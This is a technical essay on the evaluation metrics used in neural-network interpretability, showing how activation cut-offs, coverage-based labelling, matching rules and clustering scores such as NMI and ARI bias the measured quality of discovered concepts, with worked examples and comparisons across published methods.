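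Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested different activation cut-offs in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the original paper. They labelled the units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier they had trained to recognise scenes, using cut-offs that kept the top 0.25% to 4% of activations. When they kept less than 0.5%, they found fewer objects. When they kept more, more units had labels for colours, textures and large regions. Two units that had matched paintings and horses best matched the colour brown at loose cut-offs.

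The stated reason for the 0.5% cut-off is that a tight cut-off reveals what a unit is specifically sensitive to. That may be right, but the areas alone would shift the labels the same way. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so a colour fills 9% of the pixels on average. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.055 with such a colour, while one that covers 4% can reach 0.44. The tight cut-off therefore put brown at a disadvantage, whatever the unit had learned.

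*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) rejects this objection. The paper labels 100 randomly chosen units using cut-offs from the top 0.5% to the top 50% of activations, and finds that the kinds of labels change with the cut-off. It argues that larger masks can't explain the change because they also increase the intersection with small concepts, whose IoU should approach 1 even faster than that of large concepts. It concludes that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation.

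The argument about size doesn't work, because a growing mask also increases the union. For a concept that fills 0.5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU falls from 1 to 0.01 as the mask grows from 0.5% to 50% of the pixels. For a concept that fills 30%, it rises from 0.02 to 0.60. Even a unit with random activations would therefore tend to match larger concepts as its mask grows. The conclusion may still be true, but testing it requires masks of equal area from different levels of activation, which the paper's method can produce by using two cut-offs.

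It is less clear whether a different cut-off would change the ranking of networks or methods. Bau and colleagues report that the relative order of their networks stays stable, but this refers to the detector cut-off of 0.04. The experiment with looser activation cut-offs covered only one network, so it couldn't test the ranking. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the 0.5% rule to chest X-rays, acknowledges that the threshold affects the number of detectors but argues that only the comparison between models matters. That is reasonable if the models respond to concepts of similar size. If one has many units for small parts and another has many for broad regions, a looser cut-off will help the second. A cut-off can change a ranking, as in Pang and Zhao's synthetic benchmark, where one type of prediction went from last to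 first, although their predictions did not come from concept discovery.

### Choosing the cut-off from the data

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn a cut-off together with each direction instead of fixing the size of the mask. Their detector computes σ(wᵀx − b) for a patch with feature vector x, where w is the direction, b is the cut-off and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b so that each patch belongs clearly to a few directions. One penalty discourages directions with hardly any patches, and another discourages directions whose average membership exceeds a chosen limit. The masks can therefore differ in area, which removes the main defect of a fixed percentile, but the researcher still influences their size through the penalties. The labels come from Network Dissection, so the researcher must still choose a detector cut-off.

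Another option is to choose the threshold after seeing the labels. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) uses maximum informedness to examine units that had passed the 0.04 test. Informedness is recall minus the false alarm rate, which is the share of items outside the class that exceed the threshold. Maximum informedness is the largest value of this difference across thresholds and classes. The paper applies it to whole images, but the same calculation works for pixels. A random mask covering a fraction *a* of the image has an expected recall and false alarm rate of *a*, so at any fixed threshold its expected informedness is zero for a part of any size. But choosing the best threshold and class afterwards favours the unit unless the final score is computed on separate images.

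Informedness can also be high for a small part when most of the mask lies outside it. Suppose a part fills 0.5% of the pixels, and a mask contains all of it plus 1% of the remaining pixels. Informedness is 0.99, but two thirds of the mask lies outside the part and the IoU is 0.33.

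## Automatic matching by coverage

A factor needs a part name before its mask can be scored. Collins and colleagues named their cow and horse factors by hand. For all their other part results, they used an automatic rule that takes the names from the annotations.

### The rule

Let B(f, i) be the mask of factor f in image i, and P(p, i) the mask of part p in the same image. The rule has three steps:

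1. For every factor and every part, compute the coverage, which is the share of the part's pixels that fall inside the factor's masks, over all images: Cov(f, p) = Σᵢ |B(f, i) ∩ P(p, i)| / Σᵢ |P(p, i)|.
2. Attach to the factor every part with coverage above 0.5, and join the attached parts in each image into one mask, P_f(i) = ∪ⱼ P(pⱼ, i).
3. Score the factor by its dataset-wide IoU with the joined masks: IoU(f) = Σᵢ |B(f, i) ∩ P_f(i)| / Σᵢ |B(f, i) ∪ P_f(i)|.

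Collins and colleagues arrived at the value of 0.5 by experiment, and they give no results for other values.

A factor can have several names, and different factors can share a name. If two masks each contain more than half of the head pixels, they must overlap on the head, so a shared name is a sign of overlapping masks. The formulas don't specify what happens to a factor when no part's coverage reaches 0.5.

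### What coverage rewards

Coverage measures only recall. Mask pixels outside the part don't enter the formula, so enlarging a mask can raise its coverage of a part but never lower it. A mask over the whole image would match every part in the dataset. A random mask over 25% of the pixels has an expected coverage of 0.25 for a part of any size, so the rule's threshold of 0.5 is twice the chance level.

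A mask that lands on the object can easily reach the required coverage. Suppose cats fill 40% of the pixels in an image set, and a factor's masks fill 25%, all on the cats but not concentrated on any part. The expected coverage of each part is then 0.25/0.40 = 0.63, so the factor gets the name of every part of the cat. With masks of this size, the same happens whenever the object fills less than half of the pixels.

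Coverage also can't distinguish a part from a piece of that part. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring a label for a unit. In one test they deleted a random half of a concept's labels and checked whether the score fell, as it should if the original label was right. IoU fell for 94% of units, but coverage fell for only 46%. (They call coverage precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) If a mask contains 80% of a head, it will also contain about 80% of a random half of the head. A factor that covers heads will therefore usually be called "eye" and "nose" as well, whether or not the network distinguishes eyes from noses. In the opposite test, Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels at random and coverage fell for nearly every unit, so it does guard against a single name that is much too broad.

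### Why longer labels score higher

Suppose a factor's mask has 2,500 pixels. It contains all 1,500 pixels of a head and 1,000 pixels of the torso. The label and the score then depend on how large the annotators made the torso:

| Torso pixels | Coverage of the torso | Label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 1,000 / 2,100 = 0.48 | head | 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.60 |
| 1,900 | 1,000 / 1,900 = 0.53 | head + torso | 2,500 / 3,400 = 0.74 |

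The mask is the same in both rows, but with the smaller torso the label is vaguer and the score is 0.14 higher. The rule doesn't maximize the score either, since "head + torso" would have scored 2,500/3,600 = 0.69 with the larger torso.

The rise is general. Let J be a factor's IoU with its current label, and add a part with coverage *c* that doesn't overlap the parts already attached. The new part's covered pixels join the intersection, and its uncovered pixels join the union. The IoU rises exactly when c/(1 − c) > J, or equivalently when c > J/(1 + J). Since J is at most 1, J/(1 + J) is at most 0.5. So every part that passes the threshold of 0.5 raises the score, or leaves it unchanged if the part lies inside one that the label already includes, as an eye may lie inside a head.

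The same effect appears with single units. Network Dissection gives each unit one label, while *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) searched for logical formulas that combine several labels with "and", "or" and "not". For 512 units of an image classifier trained on scenes, the mean IoU of the best formula rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Part of a rise like this is automatic, because the search for longer formulas also includes the shorter ones and keeps the best.

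*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* warns that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. It sorted each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for the best three-term formula for each range. The lowest activations had the highest mean IoU, at 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest activations. Yet the formulas for the lowest range were the least informative. They were often unions such as "black or blue or grey", and untrained networks produced similar labels. The lowest range probably also covers more pixels, which would help it match broad labels.

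### Annotations that both choose and grade

The rule uses the same images' part masks twice, to name the factor in step 2 and to score that name in step 3. If the torso's coverage reached 0.53 only because of a few unusual photographs, those photographs also raise the score for "head + torso".

This kind of circularity is common. Pardyl and colleagues also use annotations to map each concept to its dominant part before computing the overlap on PartImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend choosing a label on one set of data and evaluating it on another to avoid overfitting.

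How much the double use matters depends on the number of images and of possible labels. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the search for a label as machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that fits a human concept, and labelling looks for a human concept that fits a unit. They can therefore borrow bounds from learning theory. For a simple average over n independent samples, with |C| candidate labels, all the measured scores lie within

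r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The gap grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

Pixels in one photograph are far from independent, so it is safer to count images rather than pixels and apply the formula to the mean of per-image IoUs. Four parts can form 15 labels. With δ = 0.05, r is 0.15 for 140 images and 0.80 for five. These are worst-case figures and real errors will usually be smaller, but for five images the bound is almost uninformative. The bound also assumes that the factor was fixed in advance, whereas Deep Feature Factorization fits its factors to the images on which it is scored.

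A held-out split would remove both problems. One would factorize half of the images, then fix the directions W, the cut-off and the labels. On the other half, one would solve only for H, apply the same cut-off, and score each factor against its existing label. A large drop in the score would mean that the label, the factor or the cut-off was overfitted to the first half. A check that takes less work is to redraw the images at random, with replacement, and repeat the matching many times. Yan and colleagues use this kind of resampling to give each unit a set of plausible labels instead of one. In the worked example, resampling would show how often the torso passes 0.5.

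Neither check addresses vagueness. A mask that spills from the head onto the torso in one half of the photographs will probably do so in the other half, and "head + torso" will score well in both. With a few hundred photographs and a short list of parts, I expect vagueness to distort the scores more than overfitting.

### The five iCoseg sets

Collins and colleagues first applied the rule to five sets of photographs from iCoseg, each containing 5 to 41 images. iCoseg has masks only for whole objects, so they divided these masks into parts and added masks for some background objects, such as the camels in front of the pyramids. The table lists each factor's automatic label and its IoU in percent.

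| Image set | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | torso/back/head 59; torso/leg 35 | back/head 46; torso 25; leg 21 | torso/back/head 58; head 36; torso 20; leg 16 |
| Taj Mahal | tower/building 46; dome 33 | building 45; dome 40; tower 13 | building 72; dome 43; tower 16; background 8 |
| Pyramids | pyramid 56; animal 36 | pyramid 55; animal 36; background 27 | pyramid 52; animal 37; background 27; person 12 |
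| Gymnast | torso/waist 35; arm/leg/head 20 | torso/waist 38; leg 33; arm/head 22 | torso/waist 40; leg 37; torso/arm/head 33; background 14 |
| Statue of Liberty | torso 36; torch/base/head 28 | torso 39; torch/head 23; base 14 | background 44; base 40; torso 39; torch/head 26 |

Many of the labels make sense. The pyramids and the animals in front of them have separate factors at every k, and their scores hardly change. As in the worked example, the three-part label for the elephants scores higher (58 and 59) than single parts do (between 16 and 36). Over all five sets, though, long labels have almost no advantage. Excluding the background, factors with one name average 35 and factors with several average 36. Some of the single names, such as "pyramid" and "building", cover large areas by themselves.

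The person who chooses the list of parts also influences these results. A team that tests its own method can unintentionally choose a list that suits the method's divisions. Collins and colleagues published their annotations, so others can redo the scoring with a different list. A held-out split would be a weak test because both halves would show the same elephants.

The label "background" is hard to explain with the rule as written. At k = 4, one Taj Mahal factor has this label with an IoU of 8%. If its masks cover a quarter of the pixels and more than half of the background, the background must make up less than 5% of the pixels. "Background" is more likely a fallback label for factors that match no part.

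### Five classes from PASCAL-Part

The second group of results uses annotations that other people had made. At k = 1, the single factor is labelled as the whole object for aeroplanes (42%), birds (40%) and cars (29%). For motorbikes the label is "wheel" (30%), and for cats it is "eye/head/neck/nose" (31%). The results for larger k are:

| Class | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | body/stern/tail/wing 49; wheel 2 | body/stern/wing 47; body/tail 35; wheel 2 | body/wheel/wing 44; body/tail 32; stern/tail/wing 21; wheel 1 |
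| Bird | neck/torso/wing 39; beak/eye/head/neck 13 | neck/torso/wing 43; beak/eye/head/neck/torso 30; leg 2 | neck/torso/wing 44; beak/eye/head/neck/torso 30; foot/leg 3; neck 2 |
| Car | door/roof/window 22; wheel 10 | door/headlight/licence plate 24; mirror/roof/window 20; wheel 10 | headlight/licence plate 31; mirror/roof/window 22; wheel 9; front 8 |
| Motorbike | wheel 38; person 9 | wheel 30; wheel 29; headlight 1 | wheel 33; wheel 17; background 13; person 10 |
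| Cat | eye/head/neck/nose 36; torso 24 | ear/eye/head/neck/nose 38; eye/head/neck/nose 32; torso 30 | ear/eye/head/nose 35; eye/head/nose 31; torso 27; eye/neck/nose 5 |

Here long labels do have a large advantage. From k = 2 to k = 4, factors with several names average 30% and those with one name 15%, again excluding the background. The entries are not independent, because similar factors recur at each k, but the difference is in the direction the earlier arithmetic predicts. PASCAL-Part has many small parts, and joining several brings the label closer to the mask's size.

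The rule makes it possible to estimate roughly how precise each mask was. Every attached part has coverage above 0.5, so the mask also contains more than half of the joined parts, provided these are either separate or nested inside one another. Since 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, precision lies between IoU and IoU/(1 − IoU). For the cat factor with an IoU of 36%, that is between 0.36 and 0.56, so between 44% and 64% of its mask lies outside the eyes, head, neck and nose. The bird factor labelled "beak/eye/head/neck" has an IoU of 13%, so about 85% or more of its mask lies outside those parts. For the factor labelled "neck", about 98% does. Someone who saw only the labels would assume that all three factors detect the named parts.

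At k = 3, two of the three cat factors have nearly the same label because both masks contain more than half of the eye, head, neck and nose pixels. The masks therefore overlap on those parts. The labels alone aren't enough to tell whether the network has two different representations of cat heads.

The effect of the 0.5 threshold is visible at k = 4, where one cat factor is labeled "eye/head/nose" and scores 31%, while another is labeled "eye/neck/nose" and scores 5%. The second factor was not labeled "head", so its large mask was compared with a few small parts. Its coverage of the head is not published. If the head fills 12% of the pixels and the mask contained 49% of it, slightly more coverage would have added "head" to the label and raised the score from 5% to about 23%.

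One pair of scores at k = 4 doesn't fit the rule. The car factor called "headlight/licence plate" scores 31% and the one called "wheel" scores 9%. If both masks cover a quarter of the pixels, headlights and licence plates must fill at least 8% of the image set and wheels at most 5%, but headlights and licence plates are unlikely to take up more of a photograph than wheels do. The masks may have differed in size, or the label may be incomplete, so I would not rely on the 31%.

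### The average over best matches

To compare layers, networks and values of k, Collins and colleagues condense each factorization into one number:

S = (1/k) Σ_f max_p IoU(f, p).

S scores each factor against its single best part, excluding the background, and averages these scores. The formula uses no joined labels, so long labels give no advantage, but taking a maximum introduces a different bias.

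If ten parts all had a true IoU of 0.10 with a factor, and the measurements varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of the ten would average about 0.15. With a finer list of parts, this average would be higher still. Part size also affects the matching, even without noise. Chance IoU rises with the size of the part, so a random mask's best match will nearly always be the largest part, and the chance level of S depends mainly on that part's size.

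The formula also does not require the factors to match different parts. Suppose one factorization matches the head, torso and legs with IoUs of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, which gives S = 0.43. Another with three overlapping factors on the torso, with IoUs of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, gets S = 0.55 even though it misses the head and legs.

Collins and colleagues found the best value of k to be between 3 and 5. They attribute the decline at higher k partly to factors finer than the annotations. Excluding the background probably contributes too. Even a factor that picks out the gymnast's beam perfectly is compared with a part of her body when S is computed, which lowers the average. Choosing k by this score and then reporting the IoU at that k uses the annotations again to select a favourable result.

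### The case for the rule

The rule is simple, and anyone with the masks and annotations can reproduce its labels exactly, without relying on a person's impression of a few heat maps. It considers each part separately instead of searching combinations for the highest IoU, so chance matches are less likely than in the search by Mu and Andreas.

There is also a good reason to join labels. Training a network to classify animals doesn't require it to divide them where annotators do. If it treats an elephant's back and head as one region, "back/head" describes the factor better than either name alone. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats but not to other animals. "Dog" and "cat" have IoUs of 0.67 and 0.33, while "pet" has an IoU of 1. The coverage rule would correctly join "dog" and "cat", because both have full coverage and together they make up "pet".

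Real units provide some evidence that the extra terms are meaningful. Mu and Andreas examined one unit whose single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula that added tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds reached 0.17, and the unit did respond to sports grounds in general. They inspected the formulas of 128 units by hand and judged 69% to be meaningful combinations, while the other 31% of units responded to at least some unrelated things. The classifier was also more accurate on images where units with a high IoU were active. This correlation grew stronger with longer formulas, which there would be little reason to expect if the extra terms had only inflated the scores.

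So a joined label may describe a real grouping in the network, or it may result from a mask that is too large, and IoU alone can't distinguish the two. The coverage of each named part would help tell them apart. A factor that contains 90% of the head and 90% of the torso is a better candidate for a grouping than one that contains all of the head and 53% of the torso. Precision would show how much of the mask lies outside both parts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports equivalents of coverage and precision alongside IoU, called detection accuracy and activation coverage respectively. Adding both to the tables above would take two more numbers per factor.

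## Other matching rules and what each rewards

The coverage rule can attach several part names to one factor. Other rules give each factor a single name, let many factors share a name, or reserve each name for one factor. The same masks can get quite different scores under different rules.

### Four rules on one table

Suppose a method divides photographs of cows among four exclusive concepts. This invented table counts the pixels that each concept shares with three annotated parts and the background, summed over all images:

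| Concept | Head | Torso | Legs | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 500 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 200 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |

The method has split the head in half (A and B) and merged most of the legs with the torso (C). Concept D is mostly background. A and B each have an IoU of 0.50 with the head. C has an IoU of 0.80 with the torso and 0.15 with the legs, and D has 0.05 with the legs. Here is what four rules make of these numbers:

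1. Best single label per factor: each concept gets the part with which it has the highest IoU, and the score is the mean over concepts. This gives (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.05)/4 = 0.46.
2. Dominant label: each concept gets the label that fills most of its pixels, and the rule merges concepts with the same label. A and B together cover the head perfectly, C becomes "torso", and D becomes "background". No concept is left for the legs, so the mean over the three parts is (1 + 0.80 + 0)/3 = 0.60.
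3. Hungarian matching: each part gets at most one concept and each concept at most one part. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total IoU. Here it pairs A with the head, C with the torso and D with the legs, for a mean of (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.05)/3 = 0.45.
4. Coalitions: each part gets the set of concepts whose union fits it best, and a concept can serve several parts. The head gets A and B, while the torso and the legs both get C. The mean is (1 + 0.80 + 0.15)/3 = 0.65.

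The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison. A rival method with one concept per part, each with an IoU of 0.55 and errors only on the background, would score 0.55 under all four rules. It would beat the four concepts above under best single label and Hungarian matching, but lose to them under the other two.

### What each rule hides

Doumanoglou and colleagues call Network Dissection's rule of choosing the best single label a best-effort approach, because gaps in the annotations may count against directions learned without labels. When the score is a mean over factors, like the S of Collins and colleagues, this rule does not penalize a method for missing parts. If the method in the example left out D, its score would rise from 0.46 to 0.60, although it would still have no separate concept for the legs.

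Some researchers reverse the matching rule and look for the best factor for each part. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, do this for a model that processes both images and text. For each image region that shows a concept, they take the latent whose mask has the highest IoU with that region. Their autoencoder, trained to treat related patches as a group, reached a mean IoU of 0.594 at one layer, compared with 0.516 for an ordinary autoencoder. Useless latents don't lower this score. The rule also chooses a latent separately for each region, so a high mean doesn't require the same latent to match a concept across images.

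The dominant-label rule doesn't penalize splitting a part across several concepts. The head in the example counts as perfect even though no concept covers more than half of it. In *SegDiscover*, Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022) found one concept for human faces and another for skiers in COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes whose annotators had labelled both as "person". Merging the two concepts under "person" avoids penalizing the method for a distinction that the annotators didn't make. But Huang and colleagues set the number of concepts equal to the number of labels, so whenever two concepts share a label, at least one other label gets no concept.

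Hungarian matching penalizes splitting, since only one half of the head can count. Huang and colleagues object that it can also pair a concept with a label that isn't the most common one among its pixels. For example, 93% of D is background, but it is matched to "legs" because nothing better is available.

Averaging only over matched pairs can also reward a method for finding fewer concepts. Suppose a method returns only C, which matches the torso and leaves the head and legs unmatched. The mean over matched pairs is then 0.80, up from 0.45 when the method returned three more concepts. Counting the unmatched parts as zero would give 0.27. Pardyl and colleagues use Hungarian matching to compute mean IoU per image and leave out unmatched parts. They allow up to 16 concepts per image, so most parts are probably matched, but the omission could help a method that uses very few concepts.

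Coalition matching also doesn't penalize splitting, and it hides merging. Concept C is used for both "torso" and "legs", but the mean doesn't show that the same concept was used twice.

### Purity, mutual information and the Rand index

Another option is to compare the full division of pixels into concepts with the full division into parts, without scoring individual pairs. This requires each pixel to have one concept and one part label, so overlapping maps must first be made exclusive. Three measures are common, and each is applied here to the 700 foreground pixels of the example.

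Purity labels each concept with its most common part and measures the share of pixels labeled correctly. The four concepts contribute 100, 100, 400 and 20 correct pixels, so purity is 620/700 = 0.89.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much a pixel's concept reveals about its part. The entropy H(y) = −Σ p log p expresses how hard it is to guess the part label y of a random pixel, where p is the share of pixels with each label. The mutual information I(y; c) is the amount by which this entropy falls once the concept c is known. Dividing by the average of the two entropies gives

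NMI = 2 I(y; c) / (H(y) + H(c)),

which is 0.69 for the example. A method that uses many concepts has a large H(c), and this lowers its NMI.

The Rand index (RI) looks at pairs of pixels. It is the share of pairs on which the two divisions agree, either because both put the two pixels together or because both keep them apart. In the example it is 0.82, but a random assignment with the same group sizes would already reach 0.50. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

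ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI]) = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

NMI and ARI both fall when a method splits a part. To remove this penalty, Pardyl and colleagues first replace each concept with its dominant label, including "background", and then compute the two scores on the result. The table shows the effect on the example and on two extreme cases:

| Concepts | Purity | NMI | ARI | NMI after mapping | ARI after mapping |
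|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| One concept for the whole cow | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate concept for every pixel | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A method that gives every pixel its own concept has discovered nothing, but it gets a perfect result on purity and both mapped scores. Only the unmapped NMI and ARI penalize it. The lowest possible purity is also high, since a single concept for the whole cow gets 0.57 because the torso makes up 57% of the cow's pixels.

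### From keypoints to clustering scores

Part discovery methods learn to divide objects into parts without part labels. Researchers once scored these methods mostly against hand-marked keypoints, which were easier to obtain than part masks. They took the centre of each discovered part, fitted a linear regression from these centres to the keypoints, and reported the average error.

Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, showed that this test is easy to do well on. On the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, they gave the regression only one true keypoint, the throat. The error over the whole dataset was 12.1%, compared with 12.6% for SCOPS, the best earlier method that used no class labels. A method that found one good part and three random ones would therefore have beaten SCOPS. This is probably because a bird's keypoints lie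 close together, so the position of one is a good predictor of the rest. On three subsets of the data, even the midpoint of the image predicted the keypoints better than ULD, an earlier method for finding landmarks.

Choudhury and colleagues proposed NMI and ARI instead. Neither score involves matching discovered parts to annotated ones, and the number of discovered parts can differ from the number annotated. Both also work when only some pixels have labels, so CUB's keypoints are enough to compute them. On foreground points, the throat alone had an NMI of 11.6%, compared with 32.4% for Deep Feature Factorization, 39.1% for SCOPS and 46.0% for Choudhury and colleagues' own method.

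However, the throat is a constructed counterexample, and keypoint error and foreground NMI rank the three real methods in the same order. The experiment therefore proves that a low keypoint error doesn't require good parts, but it gives less evidence of how often the old test had misranked real methods. Xia, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment*, give a more practical reason to go beyond keypoints: some applications need the extent of a part, not just its location.

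Clustering scores can also depend on whether a method has to separate the object from the background. Choudhury and colleagues also tested four-part divisions on PASCAL-Part, one object class at a time. For cows, Deep Feature Factorization had an NMI of 12.7%, while k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, had 33.0%. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because k-means received only foreground pixels, whereas the factorization also had to separate the cow from the field. Their bird results support this explanation, since on foreground points alone, k-means had an NMI of 34.9%, only slightly above the factorization's 32.4%. The datasets differ, but most of the gap on cows seems to come from the background rather than from how the two methods divide an animal.

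The protocol is still in use, with changes. Pardyl and colleagues compute NMI and ARI over foreground positions, mostly after mapping concepts to their dominant labels, and still report a keypoint error for CUB. On PartImageNet, DisParQ's ARI is 62.3% when they map the concepts and pool all images, but 26.3% when they skip the mapping and average over images.

### Seven methods on PartImageNet

In October 2026, Pardyl and colleagues published a comparison that shows how far the metrics can diverge. It covers their own DisParQ and six other methods, none of which used part or class labels. TopK SAE, PatchSAE and MSAE are sparse autoencoders, and so is the released CFM dictionary. PIP-Net and ProtoQuant are classifiers built on learned prototypes, and the comparison uses their first training stage, which needs no labels. All scores are percentages on the 1,206 validation images:

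| Method | Concepts in dictionary | Foreground purity | ARI after mapping | Mean IoU (Hungarian) | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 8,192 | 54.7 | 24.5 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| TopK SAE | 2,048 | 68.8 | 36.0 | 24.8 | 20.6 | 9.8 |
| PatchSAE | 49,152 | 76.2 | 34.9 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
| MSAE | 8,192 | 59.0 | 23.5 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| PIP-Net, stage 1 | 768 | 68.5 | 34.3 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 10.2 |
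| ProtoQuant, stage 1 | 2,048 | 82.1 | 56.3 | 33.7 | 18.1 | 7.3 |
| DisParQ | 1,024 | 81.5 | 62.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 | 16.3 |

ProtoQuant has the highest purity and nearly the lowest locality. PatchSAE ranks third on purity and last on consistency. The definitions of the last two columns explain most of these differences in rank.

Locality measures how well any concept fits a part in each image. For every part in every image, it takes the highest IoU between the part and any concept's region, then averages over images and over the 40 part labels. The 90% activation-mass rule determines each concept's region. Consistency measures how well a single concept fits the part across all images. It averages the IoU of each concept and part over every image that contains either of them, then selects the concept with the highest average for each part.

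Suppose ten concepts each cover the head perfectly in a different tenth of the photographs, perhaps because each responds to one breed of dog. Purity, locality and Hungarian IoU are all 100%. Consistency is 10%, because every concept misses the head in nine photographs out of ten. PatchSAE's scores fit this pattern, and its 49,152 latents could include many narrow concepts.

Differences between PatchSAE and the other methods could have causes other than dictionary size, but Pardyl and colleagues also varied the size of DisParQ's own dictionary. Increasing it from 1,024 to 8,192 concepts raised purity from 81.5% to 85.5% and cut consistency from 16.3% to 5.8%. Locality and Hungarian IoU each fell by about three percentage points. They ran each size only once, but the drop in consistency is large and continues at every step.

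ProtoQuant's low locality probably comes instead from diffuse concept maps. Purity and Hungarian IoU assign each position to its strongest concept and ignore weaker activations there, while locality uses each concept's full map. Suppose a concept has activation 1 on the 100 positions of a head and 0.5 on 300 other positions, where different concepts are stronger. After the assignment, it covers exactly the head, with an IoU of 1. But the head holds only 40% of its activation, so the 90% rule has to include the weaker positions. These all have the same value, so the region grows to 400 positions and the IoU drops to 0.25. ProtoQuant also has the worst impurity score in its group in the table, which suggests diffuse maps because impurity measures how widely a concept's activation spreads over different labels.

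Foreground purity is lenient in another way, because it ignores the background. A head concept that also covers the surrounding grass has the same purity as one that doesn't, although its IoU with the head is lower.

Like the coverage rule, the mapping to dominant labels uses the same images to name concepts and to score them, so Pardyl and colleagues call the mapped scores descriptive. Purity has the same weakness, and large dictionaries benefit most from it. For these metrics, PatchSAE keeps the 16 strongest latents per image, or 19,296 selections across 1,206 images. Most of its 49,152 latents therefore never appear, and many of the others may appear only once. A latent that appears in a single image gets whichever label suits that image. By contrast, each DisParQ concept has to keep one label across about 19 images on average. Fitting the mapping on PartImageNet's 20,466 training images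 would avoid this problem.

The second feature is how the settings were chosen. For each of the three autoencoders they trained, Pardyl and colleagues tried several configurations and kept the one whose evaluation scores gave the best average rank across the reported metrics. This helps the baselines overall, which makes DisParQ's lead more convincing. But the average includes classification accuracy, so the chosen configuration may do badly on a particular part metric. PatchSAE might reach a consistency above 4.4% with a smaller dictionary. DisParQ's default of 1,024 concepts, meanwhile, has the best consistency of the four sizes tested on the same images.

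Pardyl and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require naming the part each concept represents. They describe each annotated part region by the mix of concepts inside it, then rank the regions of all other images by similarity. The top-ranked region showed the same part in 79.7% of cases for DisParQ and 79.2% for ProtoQuant. Mean average precision, which also depends on how highly the other examples of the part rank, was 30.5% for DisParQ and 22.7% for ProtoQuant. Dictionary size still affects the scores, because larger dictionaries have narrower concepts, which make it easier to find one close match but harder to find every example of the part. When PatchSAE grew from 1,024 to 49,152 latents, the share of top-ranked regions showing the same part rose from 41.9% to 48.6%, while mean average precision fell from 11.8% to 8.0%.

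### Coalitions of latents

Sparse autoencoders often split a concept among several latents, so a rule that allows only one latent per label may underrate them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm that assembles a small group of latents for each label, the reverse of the coverage rule.

They trained the autoencoders on the classification token, which gives one vector per image, and matched latents to image-level labels without using heat maps or part masks. The labels were 312 attributes of the birds in CUB, such as "striped breast", and the 80 object categories of COCO. To match a latent to a label, they compared two lists of zeros and ones with an entry for every image. One list records whether the image has the label, and the other whether the latent is active at all.

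The algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, works as follows for one attribute:

1. Start with an empty coalition. The residual is the list of images with the attribute that the coalition doesn't yet cover, so at first it contains all of them.
2. Find the latent that agrees best with the residual.
3. Remove the images where this latent is active from the residual.
4. Add the same images to the coalition's prediction. The prediction is a logical OR, so it includes an image if at least one latent in the coalition is active there.
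5. Compare the prediction with the full list of images that have the attribute. If the agreement has improved, keep the latent and return to step 2, up to a maximum of k latents. If it hasn't, discard the latent and stop.

Step 5 measures agreement with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks candidates exactly as IoU does. For step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend the F0.5 score, 1.25·PR/(0.25·P + R), which gives precision more weight than recall.

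Because the coalition combines latents with a logical OR, later latents can fill gaps but can't remove false positives. Suppose ten images have a striped breast. Latent P is active in six of them, Q in the other four, and R in all ten plus six images without stripes. R has the highest F1 score, 0.77 against 0.75 for P. If the algorithm picks R first, the residual is empty and the search ends at 0.77. Under F0.5, P scores higher than R, 0.88 against 0.68, so the algorithm picks P first. Q then covers the other four images, and the coalition scores 1.

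(The printed formula for the final score joins the latents with AND, which would give P and Q a score of zero because they are never active together. The algorithm uses OR, and only that version makes sense for a coalition.)

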